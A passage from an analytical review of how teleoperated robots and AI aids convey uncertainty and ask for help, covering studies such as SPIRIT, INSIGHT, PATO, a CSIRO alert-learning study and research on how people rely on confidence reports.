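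However, a vibration based on an inaccurate distance could mislead the operator. If the robot measures a wall as 1 metre away with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres, there is a 5% chance that the wall is less than about 0.5 metres away. A designer could base the vibration on this 0.5 metre figure instead of the measured distance, so that it grows stronger as the distance shrinks or the uncertainty increases. The operator could not tell a close wall from a poorly measured one, but should slow down for both.

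Touch can also convey uncertainty. *Wrapping Haptic Displays Around Robot Arms to Communicate Learning* (2022) describes an inflatable sleeve for a robot arm that a person teaches by moving it. The air pressure rises from 1 psi when the robot is certain to 3 psi when its uncertainty is 100%, so the person feels which parts of the movement need another demonstration. The researchers compared the sleeve with a number on a screen and measured how much each demonstration reduced the robot's uncertainty. This tests what people do with the signal as well as whether they can feel it. A remote operator never touches the robot, so the sleeve would have to go on the controller.

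### SPIRIT: letting uncertainty decide who is in control

In the displays above, the person has to notice the uncertainty and respond. *SPIRIT* (Lee, Balachandran and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that also responds to uncertainty. The robot is an arm on a platform that hangs from a crane by cables and is steadied by propellers. The researchers intended it for work on refinery pipes and valves. The operator sits out of sight of the robot and moves a second arm, which the robot's arm follows. The second arm pushes back so the operator can feel the forces involved.

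The robot finds a valve by matching its 3D scan to a digital model of the site, using a neural network to estimate how the two line up. The software then pulls the arm towards the valve's estimated position. As in Belsare and colleagues' system, the arm follows a weighted mix of the operator's command and the robot's. The two commands get equal weight when the perception software's uncertainty is low, but once that uncertainty passes a threshold, the operator's command gets all the weight and the guiding force disappears.

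The guiding force works like a spring, so a perception error pulls the arm off target. Suppose the software places the valve 10 centimetres to the left of its true position, while the operator aims at the right place. If the operator and the guiding force pull equally hard, the arm settles halfway, 5 centimetres from the valve. The operator has to aim 10 centimetres to the right of the valve to compensate, and keep adjusting if the error changes.

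Lee and colleagues set the threshold at the highest uncertainty they found in normal conditions. They measure uncertainty by adding the variances for position and rotation, which discards the direction of the error. The variances of the doorway ellipse, for example, add up to 0.29 (0.5² + 0.2²) whether it lies along the doorway or across it, but the robot is more than twice as likely to get through in the first case. A single total is enough to detect a badly corrupted scan, but it could miss a small error in the one direction that matters for a grasp.

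The operator wears a headset that shows live video, a 3D model of the robot and its surroundings, the current uncertainty and the operator's share of control. The operator also hears audio cues and can override the software's choice with a foot pedal.

Fifteen people with little or no experience of teleoperation used the system to grasp a valve. They first tried three versions:

| | Video on a monitor | Headset and force feedback | Headset, force feedback and guidance |
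|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the task | 13 of 15 | 14 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Average time | 160 s | 149 s | 62 s |
| Workload rating | 11.6 | 11.7 | 7.4 |
| Usability score out of 100 | 51 | 53 | 71 |

Almost all of the improvement came with the guidance. The headset and force feedback alone saved an average of 11 seconds, which is negligible given that completion times varied by more than 100 seconds between people.

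The researchers then tested how people did when perception failed. For the full system, they corrupted the scan, which caused the system to switch the guidance off. The comparison system kept the guidance on regardless of uncertainty. A real failure there might have broken the robot, so the researchers simulated one by shaking the guiding target by 10 centimetres, ten times a second. All 15 people succeeded with the full system, in 78 seconds on average, but only 6 succeeded with the comparison system, where the average time was 335 seconds.

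Nine people therefore failed without the switch and succeeded with it, which is strong evidence that removing bad guidance helps. Lee and colleagues think the 40% success rate without the switch may overstate how often operators would succeed in a real failure, because a sudden error could damage the robot. But operators who could turn the guidance off themselves as soon as the arm started shaking might do much better than 40%.

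The experiment doesn't show whether seeing the uncertainty helped, because the software switched control automatically. An operator who never looked at the uncertainty would still have avoided the bad guidance. To separate the two effects, researchers could test one version that switches automatically without showing uncertainty and another that shows it but leaves the switching to the operator.

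Participants liked the interface. On a scale from 1 to 8, they gave an average of 6.8 to the statement that the headset helped them stay aware of the robot and of shifts in control, and 6.3 to the same statement about force feedback. They gave 6.1 for awareness of how much control they had, but only 5.2 for being able to anticipate the robot's actions. Lee and colleagues conclude that the interface helped people understand the robot's confidence. But the questions were about control, and a person who feels the guiding force disappear can know that control has shifted without knowing why.

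In later demonstrations, Lee and colleagues corrupted the scan without warning while an operator moved heavy objects and closed a valve. Each time, the system switched the guidance off and the operator finished the task. They acknowledge that this fallback works only if the task can be done by hand. They also tested only artificial failures in controlled settings, with noise deliberately worse than normal sensor error. A smaller error might stay below the threshold, and the guidance would then keep pulling the arm to the wrong place.

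### Will the ground hold the robot?

Outdoors, the operator and the robot may disagree about whether the robot can cross a patch of ground. *Tele-Traversability* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on this problem. A robot that judges terrain by its shape may treat a bush as a solid obstacle, while the operator can see that the bush would bend. But the robot may detect from vibrations the operator can't feel that its wheels are starting to slip.

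Feng and colleagues compare three ways of showing the robot's assessment of the ground. An overlay that marks ground as passable or impassable uses little bandwidth and fits easily over video, but it can't show degrees of risk. A continuous map of difficulty shows more detail but can overwhelm the operator. The third option labels the type of ground and adds layers for risk and uncertainty, sometimes with touch feedback.

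Average difficulty can hide a serious risk. Suppose two patches of ground each delay the robot by 2 minutes on average. The first is gravel, which always delays it by 2 minutes. The second is a dry crust over mud, which delays it by 1 minute in 95% of crossings and by 21 minutes in the other 5%, when the robot breaks through. A map coloured by average delay would show both patches in the same colour. Some planning software therefore also calculates the conditional value at risk, which is the average over the worst outcomes. For the worst 5% of crossings, it is 2 minutes on the gravel and 21 minutes on the crust.

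Operators may not weigh such figures as the software does. Feng and colleagues describe a gap between the risk a robot calculates and the risk an operator perceives, and note that the operator's judgement changes with workload, experience and trust. They propose several measures for future experiments. One is the share of displays from which an operator can correctly state the robot's judgement. Another compares the points at which each would refuse to go on:

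alignment = 1 − |operator's threshold − robot's threshold| / range,

with a minimum of 0. If the robot refuses slopes above 20 degrees, the operator refuses those above 26, and the range is 30 degrees, the alignment is 0.8. This is a measure of agreement, not accuracy. If the robot can really climb only 15 degrees, both are wrong, and a display that brought the operator's threshold down to 20 would raise the alignment to 1 without making a 20-degree slope safe.

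Feng and colleagues therefore also want experiments to measure results such as collisions, interventions and time. They call their own measures preliminary, and nobody has yet shown that an overlay that scores well on them improves driving. An operator might interpret every colour correctly in a test and still drive into mud while watching the camera, because it is hard to attend to the map and the video at once.

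### When the picture is out of date

All of these displays depend on sensors that can fail. In *Reducing Cognitive Load Using Adaptive Uncertainty Visualization*, Block (2013) explains that showing operators what is causing the uncertainty informs their decisions but uses attention they also need for other things.

The display could show the fault's effect on the map and give the cause on request. If smoke reduces a laser's useful range from 8 metres to 3, a ring around the robot could shrink to match, and the operator would see immediately that the laser no longer covers the far end of the corridor. The operator still needs the cause to decide what to do, because it might be possible to remove dust from a lens but not to clear the smoke.

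Delayed video is harder to notice because the picture looks normal. With a delay of 0.8 seconds, a robot moving at 0.5 metres per second is 0.4 metres ahead of its position on screen. Feng and colleagues note that delay worsens performance and increases the operator's mental workload. The operator can feel a steady delay, though, because the robot responds late to every command.

A frozen picture can be more misleading. If the robot is parked in front of a pressure gauge, a frozen image looks exactly like a live one. A moving robot will seem to have stopped, and the operator may push the joystick further forward. Five seconds later, the robot could be 2.5 metres further on.

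A counter showing the age of the picture would reveal a lost connection if it runs on the operator's computer. A counter that the robot draws into the video would freeze with the picture. If the camera freezes while the connection still works, the same image will keep arriving with new timestamps, so the counter would not show the fault. Software could detect this by checking whether the picture changes when the wheels turn.

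A confidence report may not reveal the fault either. A perception program that repeatedly receives the same clear image will probably report the same confidence each time. *SPIRIT*'s uncertainty check responds to scans that look abnormal, so it might pass a clean scan that is ten seconds old.

A robot's map can also go out of date while every sensor works. Stotko, Krumpen and colleagues (2019), in *A VR System for Immersive Teleoperation and Live Exploration*, let people drive a robot inside a 3D reconstruction of its surroundings. People rated it better than ordinary video for knowing where they were and for getting around narrow corners. But an area the robot scanned ten seconds ago can look as solid as one it is scanning now, and a person walking at normal speed covers about 14 metres in ten seconds. Fading the older parts would show which areas the robot is no longer scanning.

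To test whether such warnings change what operators do, researchers could freeze the video without notice and measure how far the robot travels before the operator stops it, with and without an age counter. They could also ask operators afterwards what the counter meant, since an operator might understand the counter but never have looked at it.

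## Should a robot show its confidence all the time or speak up only when it needs help?

In 2013 the slalom team advised that the robot stay quiet while it is doing well and alert the operator when it needs help. The operator can then do other work, but each alert interrupts that work and may come too late. A permanent display doesn't interrupt, but it helps only if the operator keeps checking it. Drivers spent about 12% of their viewing time on the heartbeat display described earlier. Some pilots who tried the dogfight display that Taylor describes wanted its indicator of who had the advantage to appear only when they were on the defensive.

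### An indicator that people ignored

In *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, Okamura and Yamada (2020) tested whether a well-timed cue works where a permanent display does not. People flew a simulated drone along a road. At each checkpoint they could examine a photograph for potholes themselves or let the drone do it. An indicator in the corner of the screen always showed the drone's reliability, which was 90% for the first six checkpoints. Then a thunderstorm began and the drone's reliability fell to 50%, while people's accuracy stayed at 80% or higher.

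The software looked for people who relied on the drone when they would probably have done better themselves. If someone did this at a checkpoint and at one or both of the previous two, a cue appeared. The table shows how often people inspected the photographs themselves:

| Cue | Good weather | Storm |
|---|---|---|
| None (indicator only) | 15% | 22% |
| Red warning triangle | 11% | 37% |
| Falling tone | 20% | 42% |
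| Drone with cartoon eyes | 20% | 37% |
| Written message | 17% | 63% |

All four groups with cues changed their behaviour significantly, but people who had only the indicator did not, although they could also see and hear the storm. The written message, "This choice might not be a good idea", had the largest effect, perhaps because it was the only cue that referred to the decision. In the storm, the group that saw this message got 72% of inspections right, compared with 60% for the group without cues, but the differences in accuracy between groups were not statistically significant.

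Inspecting by hand was better throughout the storm, so the message was always good advice. The experiment shows that people follow such a message but didn't test whether they can tell when to ignore it. The researchers set the drone's reliability themselves, whereas a real system would have to estimate it. The message also appeared only after someone had relied on the drone at least twice, which would be too late for a robot approaching a staircase.

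*Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction* (Fukuchi and Yamada, 2023) tested a program that tried to prevent poor decisions about relying on an AI by choosing when to show the AI's confidence. People decided whether to read distorted text themselves or leave it to the AI. The program predicted how likely each person was to choose the AI, with and without seeing its confidence, and showed the confidence if that would bring the likelihood closer to the AI's chance of success. In one case, the AI had an 85% chance of being right. The program predicted a 35% chance that the person would choose the AI without seeing its confidence and a 66% chance with it, so it showed the confidence. People decided about as well when the program showed the confidence rarely as when it showed it often. When the confidence appeared at random, showing it less often made decisions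 worse.

However, the program is designed to get people to choose the AI as often as it is right, which is the wrong target. Someone who can read the text only half the time should always choose an AI that is right 85% of the time. Fukuchi and Yamada acknowledge that the method ignores how well the person would do without the AI.

### Deciding when to ask

The simplest rule is for the robot to ask for help when it is visibly in trouble, such as when it has barely moved for 12 seconds. Operators can easily understand a fixed threshold like this, but the alert goes off only after the robot is in trouble. An uncertainty trigger can alert them earlier, because it goes off when the robot is too uncertain about what to do next.

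A robot that asks for help earlier usually also asks more often. In *INSIGHT*, Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025) compared three ways to trigger help requests from a robot arm controlled by a foundation model. One was a simple threshold on uncertainty, set by conformal prediction. The other two were small neural networks that detected patterns in the uncertainty. The researchers trained one network on individual steps that an expert had marked as needing help, and the other only on whether whole runs succeeded.

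| Trigger | Requests per successful run | Requests per failed run | First request in a failed run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple threshold | 0.46 | 1.7 | Step 6.9 |
| Network trained on marked steps | 0.71 | 7.1 | Step 5.6 |
| Network trained on whole runs | 0.12 | 1.6 | Step 7.9 |

The network trained on marked steps triggered help requests earliest but also interrupted successful runs most often. In a separate test against the expert's judgement, 80% of its requests came at steps that needed help, compared with 32% for the simple threshold. Both methods detected about four-fifths of the steps that needed help. The network trained on whole runs was correct in 85% of its requests but detected only 19% of those steps.

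A robot may also need to ask for help even when it could succeed. *PATO* (Dass, Pertsch and colleagues, 2022) describes a system for recording the demonstrations that engineers use to train robots. A robot arm carries out the parts of a kitchen task it already knows and asks a person to do the rest. It asks when the networks in an ensemble disagree about the next movement, which suggests an unfamiliar situation, or when it predicts several different next goals, such as putting a pan on the stove or in the oven. The person can also take over at any time.

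Sixteen people used the system while solving puzzles on a screen that could show the puzzles or the robot, but not both at once. They also used an earlier system, ThriftyDAgger, which asks for help when the robot seems unlikely to reach its goal.

| | Time per demonstration | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 110 s | 0.25 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 106 s | 13 |
| PATO | 85 s | 16 |

ThriftyDAgger rarely asked for help when there were two possible next tasks, because the robot could do either one. It picked at random and carried out the wrong one in 48% of cases. PATO asked correctly in 82% of cases. People also reported a lower workload and more trust with PATO, probably because they had fewer mistakes to correct.

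Robots that ask for help at the right moments also let one person supervise several of them. In a simulation with ten people, an operator with four robots recorded 28 demonstrations in four minutes, compared with 11 for an operator driving one robot without assistance. People lost time switching between robots, so four robots did not produce four times as much as one.

### Help can make things worse

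All these triggers depend on the person's help being useful. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, tested this with 27 people who watched a simulated robot explore four sets of tunnels. In each set, participants could intervene once by placing a waypoint on the map for the robot to drive to. The researchers then simulated the result and compared it with leaving the robot alone.

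Intervening generally helped in three of the four scenarios. In the fourth, the robot covered more ground when left alone. It had no serious trouble until near the end, when it chose a long tunnel it had already explored instead of a short new one. Only a few participants noticed this mistake, so most of the others probably redirected a robot that was doing well.

Across all four scenarios, the robot did not cover significantly more ground after novices intervened than alone. More experienced people did better. Novices intervened earliest, yet rated their confidence in their interventions at 7.0 out of 10, about the same as the experts' 6.8. There were only five experts, and participants could not correct a bad waypoint with a second one, so the experiment may exaggerate the harm. Most participants, especially novices, preferred the robot to ask for help.

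A robot that asks for help may still get bad advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report on driverless cars from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote assistant gave the car incorrect information.

Suppose the burden of taking over is a tenth as large as the benefit of success. Under the take-over rule, the robot should ask for help only if the operator's chance of success is more than 10 percentage points higher than its own. It shouldn't ask in thick smoke if it has a 30% chance of getting through and the operator has a 35% chance. It should ask at a cluttered doorway if it has a 60% chance and the operator has a 95% chance. A robot that asked whenever its confidence fell below 50% would wrongly ask in the smoke and wrongly stay silent at the doorway.

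### The 2026 CSIRO study

Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, trained a robot to compare the progress it would make alone with the progress that would follow if a person intervened. The software learned to estimate both from 134 simulated missions, using how much new ground the robot had covered in each situation. The work comes from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and builds on data from the tunnel study.

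The researchers used reinforcement learning, which favours actions that lead to higher rewards, to train a policy for choosing between asking for help and carrying on. The two estimates served as extra training exercises, so that the network would retain information relevant to that choice, but they do not trigger an alert directly. The robot earned 1 point for a step that uncovered new ground and lost 1 for a step that did not. It earned between 6 and 11 points for an alert followed by a useful intervention and lost 1 if the intervention was useless. The reward did not account for the disruption to the operator's other work.

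The researchers also simulated a much simpler rule that used the two estimates directly. The robot asked for help when its predicted progress was below 0.2 without help and above 0.2 with help, on scales from 0 to 1. With simulated novices, the robot explored 190 square metres using fixed thresholds, 205 using the simple rule and 217 using the learned policy. The simple rule therefore achieved more than half of the learned policy's improvement over fixed thresholds.

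It is less clear how much the estimate of the person's helpfulness contributed. A version of the policy trained without it explored 216 square metres with simulated novices, almost as much as the full policy. But the full policy made more progress in the ten seconds after an alert, 12.0 square metres compared with 8.1.

Twenty people, mostly novices, then supervised a real Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, as it explored an outdoor area. Each had three 10-minute sessions in random order: one without alerts, one with threshold alerts and one with learned alerts. Threshold alerts went off when the robot had moved less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds or found no new ground for 10 seconds. Participants could respond by placing waypoints. Meanwhile, they had to check the labels the robot gave to objects it detected.

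| | No alerts | Threshold alerts | Learned alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Workload rating | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Number of alerts | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts that succeeded | – | 47% | 63% |
| Trust rating | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 |

With learned alerts, people explored significantly more ground and reported a significantly lower workload than in either of the other sessions. Workload was highest without alerts, probably because people had to keep checking on the robot. Participants said alerts let them check less often and helped most when they were busy with the labels. Trust did not differ significantly, so an alert policy can change results without a detectable change in trust, as the confidence signal did on the slalom course.

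An alert counted as successful if a person intervened and the robot then made progress before the next alert or the end of the session. Multiplying the averages gives about 8 successful and 9 failed threshold alerts per session, compared with about 7 successful and 4 failed learned ones. The learned policy seems to have helped partly by avoiding interruptions that would have achieved nothing.

The comparison of success rates is also slightly biased in favour of the learned policy. Its alerts came about 56 seconds apart on average, compared with 35 seconds for the threshold alerts, so the robot had longer to make progress before the next one. The difference in explored area is not affected by this. But the researchers did not report how accurately people checked the labels, so some of the extra exploration may have come from people doing that task less well. They also did not test a continuous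 confidence display, which might have reduced workload in a different way.

### Alert fatigue

People who receive too many alerts may respond more slowly or stop responding, a problem known as alert fatigue. False alerts contribute through the "cry wolf" effect, but justified alerts can also wear people down because each one takes attention. Jiang and colleagues give alert fatigue as a reason to limit requests but did not measure it, and ten minutes was probably too short to do so. At the rates in their experiment, an operator working an eight-hour shift with one robot would receive about 820 threshold alerts or 510 learned ones, so even the better, learned policy might be exhausting.

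With many robots, requests for help can also arrive faster than people can answer them. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 driverless cars. The assistants answer the cars' requests but do not watch the cars continuously. This works only if few cars need help at once.

In December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions in one day, and the surge of requests created a backlog. Some answers came late, which added to the congestion. Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety quoted by Fortune (2025), called the episode an "operational management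 failure" rather than a failure of the cars' software.

A queue can grow quickly when cars request help faster than assistants can answer. If each answer takes 30 seconds, 70 assistants can handle 140 requests a minute. A fleet of 3,000 cars that each request help once every half hour makes 100 requests a minute, which is within that capacity. If each car requests help every 15 minutes, 200 requests arrive every minute, and after ten minutes 600 cars are waiting. A new request then takes more than four minutes to be answered. A threshold for requesting help that works for one car can therefore fail when the same event makes the whole fleet uncertain.

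Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This makes sense if the assistants were nearly always confirming what the cars already planned to do, but Waymo does not say how often the assistants disagreed. Outsiders also can't easily judge how much the cars depend on people, because all seven companies that Senator Edward J. Markey's office questioned refused to disclose how often their cars need help.

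### What silence comes to mean

When a robot asks for help at the right moments, its operator learns to assume that nothing is wrong when it is silent. How safe this is depends on how well the robot detects its own failures. In *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues (2025) tested two versions of an image classifier that were both right 80% of the time. Before each answer, the screen stated whether the classifier needed assistance. One version based this on the probability it gave its own answer, and the other on a separate network trained to predict mistakes.

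In the first round, eight people classified 50 images with each version. On average, they let through 4.75 of the classifier's roughly 10 errors with the first version and 2.4 with the second. They took over unnecessarily 9.4 times with the first version and 4.1 times with the second. They had to decide whether to help before seeing the classifier's answer, so they had little besides its statement to base that decision on. An operator who is busy with another task is in a similar position when a robot stays silent.

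A silent robot can also be much more likely to fail in one place than in another, even though the operator's screen looks the same. In a familiar building, a robot might fail on 5% of stretches, ask for help before 80% of those failures, and ask needlessly on 10% of the other stretches. When it is silent, the chance that it is about to fail is only about 1%. In an unfamiliar building, it might fail on 40% of stretches, ask before only 40% of those failures, and still ask needlessly on 10% of the others. The chance of failure when it is silent is then 31%.

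When a robot adapts to its operator, the meaning of its silence can change too. In Warmsley and colleagues' first round, the classifier initially asked for help whenever its confidence was below 50%. Each request the person ignored lowered this threshold by 5 points, and each intervention without a request raised it by 5. But a person may ignore a request because they are busy, not because it was unnecessary. After four ignored requests, the threshold would be 30%, and a robot with 35% confidence would carry on without asking. An operator who didn't know the threshold had dropped would take its silence as reassurance.

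A robot may also be silent because its connection has failed. A small light that stays on while messages are arriving would let the operator tell a lost connection from a robot that needs no help, and would take much less attention than a changing confidence figure. The operator might not notice the light go out, so the robot also needs to respond safely on its own. Several driverless car companies told Markey's office that their cars typically pull over if they can't reach a remote assistant in time.

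## Why do operators sometimes ignore confidence reports or trust a robot more because of them?

An operator who ignores a confidence report may be making a mistake, or may have worked out that the report is useless. Many experiments can't distinguish the two because they measure how often people agree with a machine, not whether they agree when they should.

### A robot with random confidence

In *How Confidence Information Influences Trust and Reliance in Human-Robot Teams*, Wolff (2022) recruited 66 volunteers to work with a robot searching a simulated disaster site for victims. The robot, which an experimenter secretly controlled, scanned each victim and recommended one of four responses: no action, a first-aid kit, a medical team or an evacuation. The participant then made the decision. Each participant did two missions with up to 20 victims, and in one mission the robot also gave its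 confidence in each recommendation.

Wolff correctly told participants that the robot was right 70% of the time. The confidence figures also averaged 70%, but Wolff randomised them across victims, so a recommendation with a high figure was no more likely to be right than one with a low figure.

Such figures are worse than a constant 70%, and a participant's best option was to ignore them. Suppose that half of them are 55% and half are 85%. The robot is right 70% of the time at both levels, so the reports have no resolution and a calibration error of 0.15², or 0.0225. Their Brier score is 0.2325, compared with 0.21 for a robot that reports 70% every time.

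Participants may have ignored the confidence figures. Their decisions matched the robot's recommendations 72.4% and 71.5% of the time in the two missions with confidence figures, and 70.1% and 69.7% without them. These results are weak evidence of how people would use figures that carried some information.

According to the thesis's abstract, trust was higher when participants received confidence information. On a seven-point scale, average trust was 5.34 with the information and 5.20 without it in the first mission, and 5.14 and 5.09 in the second. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.121), and Wolff acknowledges that the sample was too small. The experiment therefore does not show whether a meaningless confidence figure can raise trust.

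### Why the agreement rate can't show appropriate reliance

Wolff treated 70% agreement with a robot that is right 70% of the time as properly calibrated reliance. But people can reach 70% agreement in very different ways. With 20 victims, the robot is right about 14 and wrong about 6:

| What the participant does | Agrees with the robot | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the robot only when it is right, and corrects its errors | 14 of 20 | 20 |
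| Ignores the robot and judges every victim correctly | 14 of 20 | 20 |
| Follows the robot on 14 victims at random | 14 of 20 | about 10 to 12 |
| Follows all 6 wrong recommendations and 8 right ones | 14 of 20 | 8 |
| Always follows the robot | 20 of 20 | 14 |

Someone who has no idea when the robot is wrong should always follow it, yet Wolff's standard would count that as over-reliance.

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) used a stricter measure, the share of disagreements in which people switched to the machine's answer. This excludes people who reached the same answer independently. To find out whether people switched at the right times, researchers also have to count right and wrong recommendations separately.

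Counting takeovers has the same weakness, as the 100-stretch factory route in the first section showed. One can also work out from that route how accurate a display must be to be worth following. Suppose that it flags 20 stretches and the operator takes over on all of them. Each takeover adds 0.35 on a hard stretch (0.45 more successes, minus the cost of 0.1) and loses 0.1 on an easy one. If h of the flagged stretches are hard, the operator's result changes by

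0.35h − 0.1(20 − h) = 0.45h − 2.

If the flags are random, they include four hard stretches on average, and the operator nets 85.8, compared with 86 for never taking over. If 12 of the 20 flagged stretches are hard, the operator nets 89.4.

Ignoring random flags is therefore slightly better than obeying them. But flags would be worth following if they included just five hard stretches, so an operator who ignored a display because it was often wrong could lose a lot.

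### When the operator already has a better cue

Even accurate confidence figures might have added little in Wolff's experiment. Whenever the robot was wrong, participants could tell from something in the victim's surroundings, such as dust or fire. Similarly, a supervisor can see that a robot has stopped without reading its confidence.

In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) tested informative confidence reports. They had 131 students choose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions, with advice from a program that was right 75% of the time. About half the students also saw whether the program was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. These students knew from training that the labels meant the advice was 90% or 60% likely to be right, and both figures were accurate.

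The students used the labels, accepting correct advice 91% of the time when the program was highly confident and 87% when it was only somewhat confident. But they rejected wrong advice less often when the program was highly confident, 64% of the time compared with 74%. The averages imply that students made the right choice on about 85% of missions with the labels and 84% without them. Trust did not differ significantly with and without the labels either.

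The students had little to gain from the labels because they could check the advice against the map. During training, without the program, they had chosen correctly 82% to 84% of the time. If they had accepted every highly confident recommendation and changed nothing else, their accuracy would have risen by less than one percentage point.

A display of how the program had scored each vehicle helped more. It let students see which conditions the program had overlooked or miscalculated, and their acceptance of correct advice rose from about 86% to 91%. But they were no better at rejecting wrong advice, so this display also made them more inclined to agree.

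A person may also have no better alternative when the machine's confidence is low. In Zhang and colleagues' first experiment, 72 people predicted from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They were right 65% of the time on their own, compared with 75% for the model. Those who saw the model's confidence adopted its answers more often when that confidence was high, but their final predictions were no more accurate.

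Cases where the model had low confidence were also hard for people, who were less accurate than the model at every confidence level. In the take-over rule, both the machine's chance of success (p) and the person's (q) had fallen. Some of the icing pilots described earlier may have overlooked this. Tatasciore and colleagues note that a common strategy among these pilots was to reject all low-confidence advice, even when it was correct.

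### When there is no time to use the report

Busy operators might miss a confidence report or decide that it isn't worth reading, but there is less evidence for this. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* suggests that people under a high workload may stop tracking how well automation performs and rely on their earlier judgements. This is a conjecture, because participants in that study had only one task.

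In Pearson (2016), 126 people chose the safest route for a military convoy while an automated tool and a person gave them conflicting advice. Their trust in the automation fell as workload rose. The icing pilots who knew only the aid's overall reliability seemed to react the opposite way, following wrong advice more when they were busy. Both results can be true, because someone with no time to check advice may follow it without trusting it.

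Ignoring a report can also be the right decision for a busy operator. If other work doubles the penalty for taking over on the factory route to 0.2, acting on 20 flags changes the result by 0.45h − 4, where h is the number of flagged stretches that are hard. If eight are hard, acting on the flags improves an unhurried operator's result by 1.6 but worsens a busy operator's by 0.4.

The format of a report affects how long it takes to read. In Wolff's experiment, average trust was higher with confidence figures than without them among participants who received information as graphics (5.55 versus 4.80), but lower among those who received text (4.82 versus 5.56). Wolff suggests that text may have increased workload. The analysis was unplanned and the groups were small, so the pattern needs replication, but opposite effects like these could cancel out in the overall average.

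### When people have seen the robot fail

When operators see a robot make an error, its later statements may not outweigh that direct evidence. The Army Research Laboratory's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* (2019) describes an experiment in which people watched simulated teams of soldiers and a small ground robot on a training course. The robot sometimes misunderstood an event and did the wrong thing. It always gave the reasons for its actions and the outcome it expected, and in some trials it also gave the logic behind its decisions.

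People who saw the robot make an error rated its reliability lower afterwards, no matter how much it explained. Their ratings rose slowly if it made no more mistakes, but they remained less sure of those ratings than people who had never seen an error. But more detailed explanations raised trust when the robot was collecting or filtering information.

Lowering the ratings was reasonable, since an explanation of the robot's logic doesn't show how often that logic works. The participants only watched, so the experiment can't show whether they would have taken over more often or at better moments.

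*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) tested how errors affect people's use of confidence reports. Participants saw a simulated AI's answers to 60 invented questions, along with its confidence in each. They judged whether each answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgement, and then learned whether the AI was right. For one group, answers 11 to 15 were all wrong, though the AI's stated confidence in them was 70% to 100%. Its confidence in the other answers was informative.

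People who had seen the five errors bet about 5 cents on later questions, compared with 7 cents in a group that had not. They judged the AI's answers correctly 78% of the time, compared with 89% in the other group. Five correct answers given with very low confidence had a smaller negative effect. In a further test, a single confidently wrong answer had no statistically significant effect on bets.

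Dhuliawala and colleagues treat the bets as a measure of trust in the AI. But people could also win by betting that an answer was wrong, so a small bet suggests uncertainty about what the confidence figure meant. After the AI gave a few wrong answers with high confidence, people made less use of its confidence figures, even though the figures had become informative again.

### Do people notice when confidence is too high or too low?

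Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, varied the stated confidence of an AI that helped people identify the city in a photograph. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%. People did ten practice tasks and then 30 more. The 126 people in the first experiment never learned which answers were right. In the second experiment, the researchers told another 126 people before practice whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and gave them feedback during practice.

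| | 60% stated | 70% stated | 80% stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice adopted, no help | 40% | 57% | 70% |
| Recognised the miscalibration, no help | 29% | – | 26% |
| Recognised the miscalibration, with help | 76% | – | 74% |
| Accuracy gained from the AI, no help | 6.5 points | 11.9 points | 7.2 points |
| Accuracy gained from the AI, with help | 7.0 points | 12.5 points | 8.0 points |

Without help, people detected the miscalibration less often than if they had guessed at random among the three possible answers. Most thought the confidence was about right, and they trusted all three AIs about equally. But the stated confidence strongly affected how often they took the advice, so they relied too much on the overconfident AI and too little on the underconfident one.

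Detection probably improved mainly because people were told the answer. Ten practice tasks are too few to discover a gap of ten percentage points, because an AI that is right 80% of the time would get seven or fewer out of ten right about 32% of the time.

Knowing about the miscalibration did not significantly improve results. People came to trust both the AI's confidence and its predictions less, although its accuracy had not changed. Lewis and colleagues describe earlier research in which distrust of one faulty function spread to other functions controlled by the same subsystem, and something similar may have happened here.

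The wording of the warning may also have led people to underuse the overconfident AI. Its example of overconfidence was an AI that reports 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, which is twice the real gap. Someone who subtracted 20 points from an average confidence of 80% would put the AI's accuracy at 60%, below the 65% that people achieved alone, and would reject its advice. This can't explain why people also underused the underconfident AI, since the same reasoning should have led them to trust it more.

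People can learn to correct for inaccurate confidence reports if they get enough feedback. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people judged whether an AI had correctly identified the most common colour among moving dots. The colours were equally common, so people could base their judgements only on the AI's confidence. They were told the right answer after each of 50 trials.

| AI's confidence | Correct judgements, first ten trials | Correct judgements, last ten trials |
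|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

When the scale was reversed, so that high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong, 44% of people failed to learn it, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups.

Li and Steyvers model a person's estimate v that the AI is right, given a stated confidence c, as

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c)).

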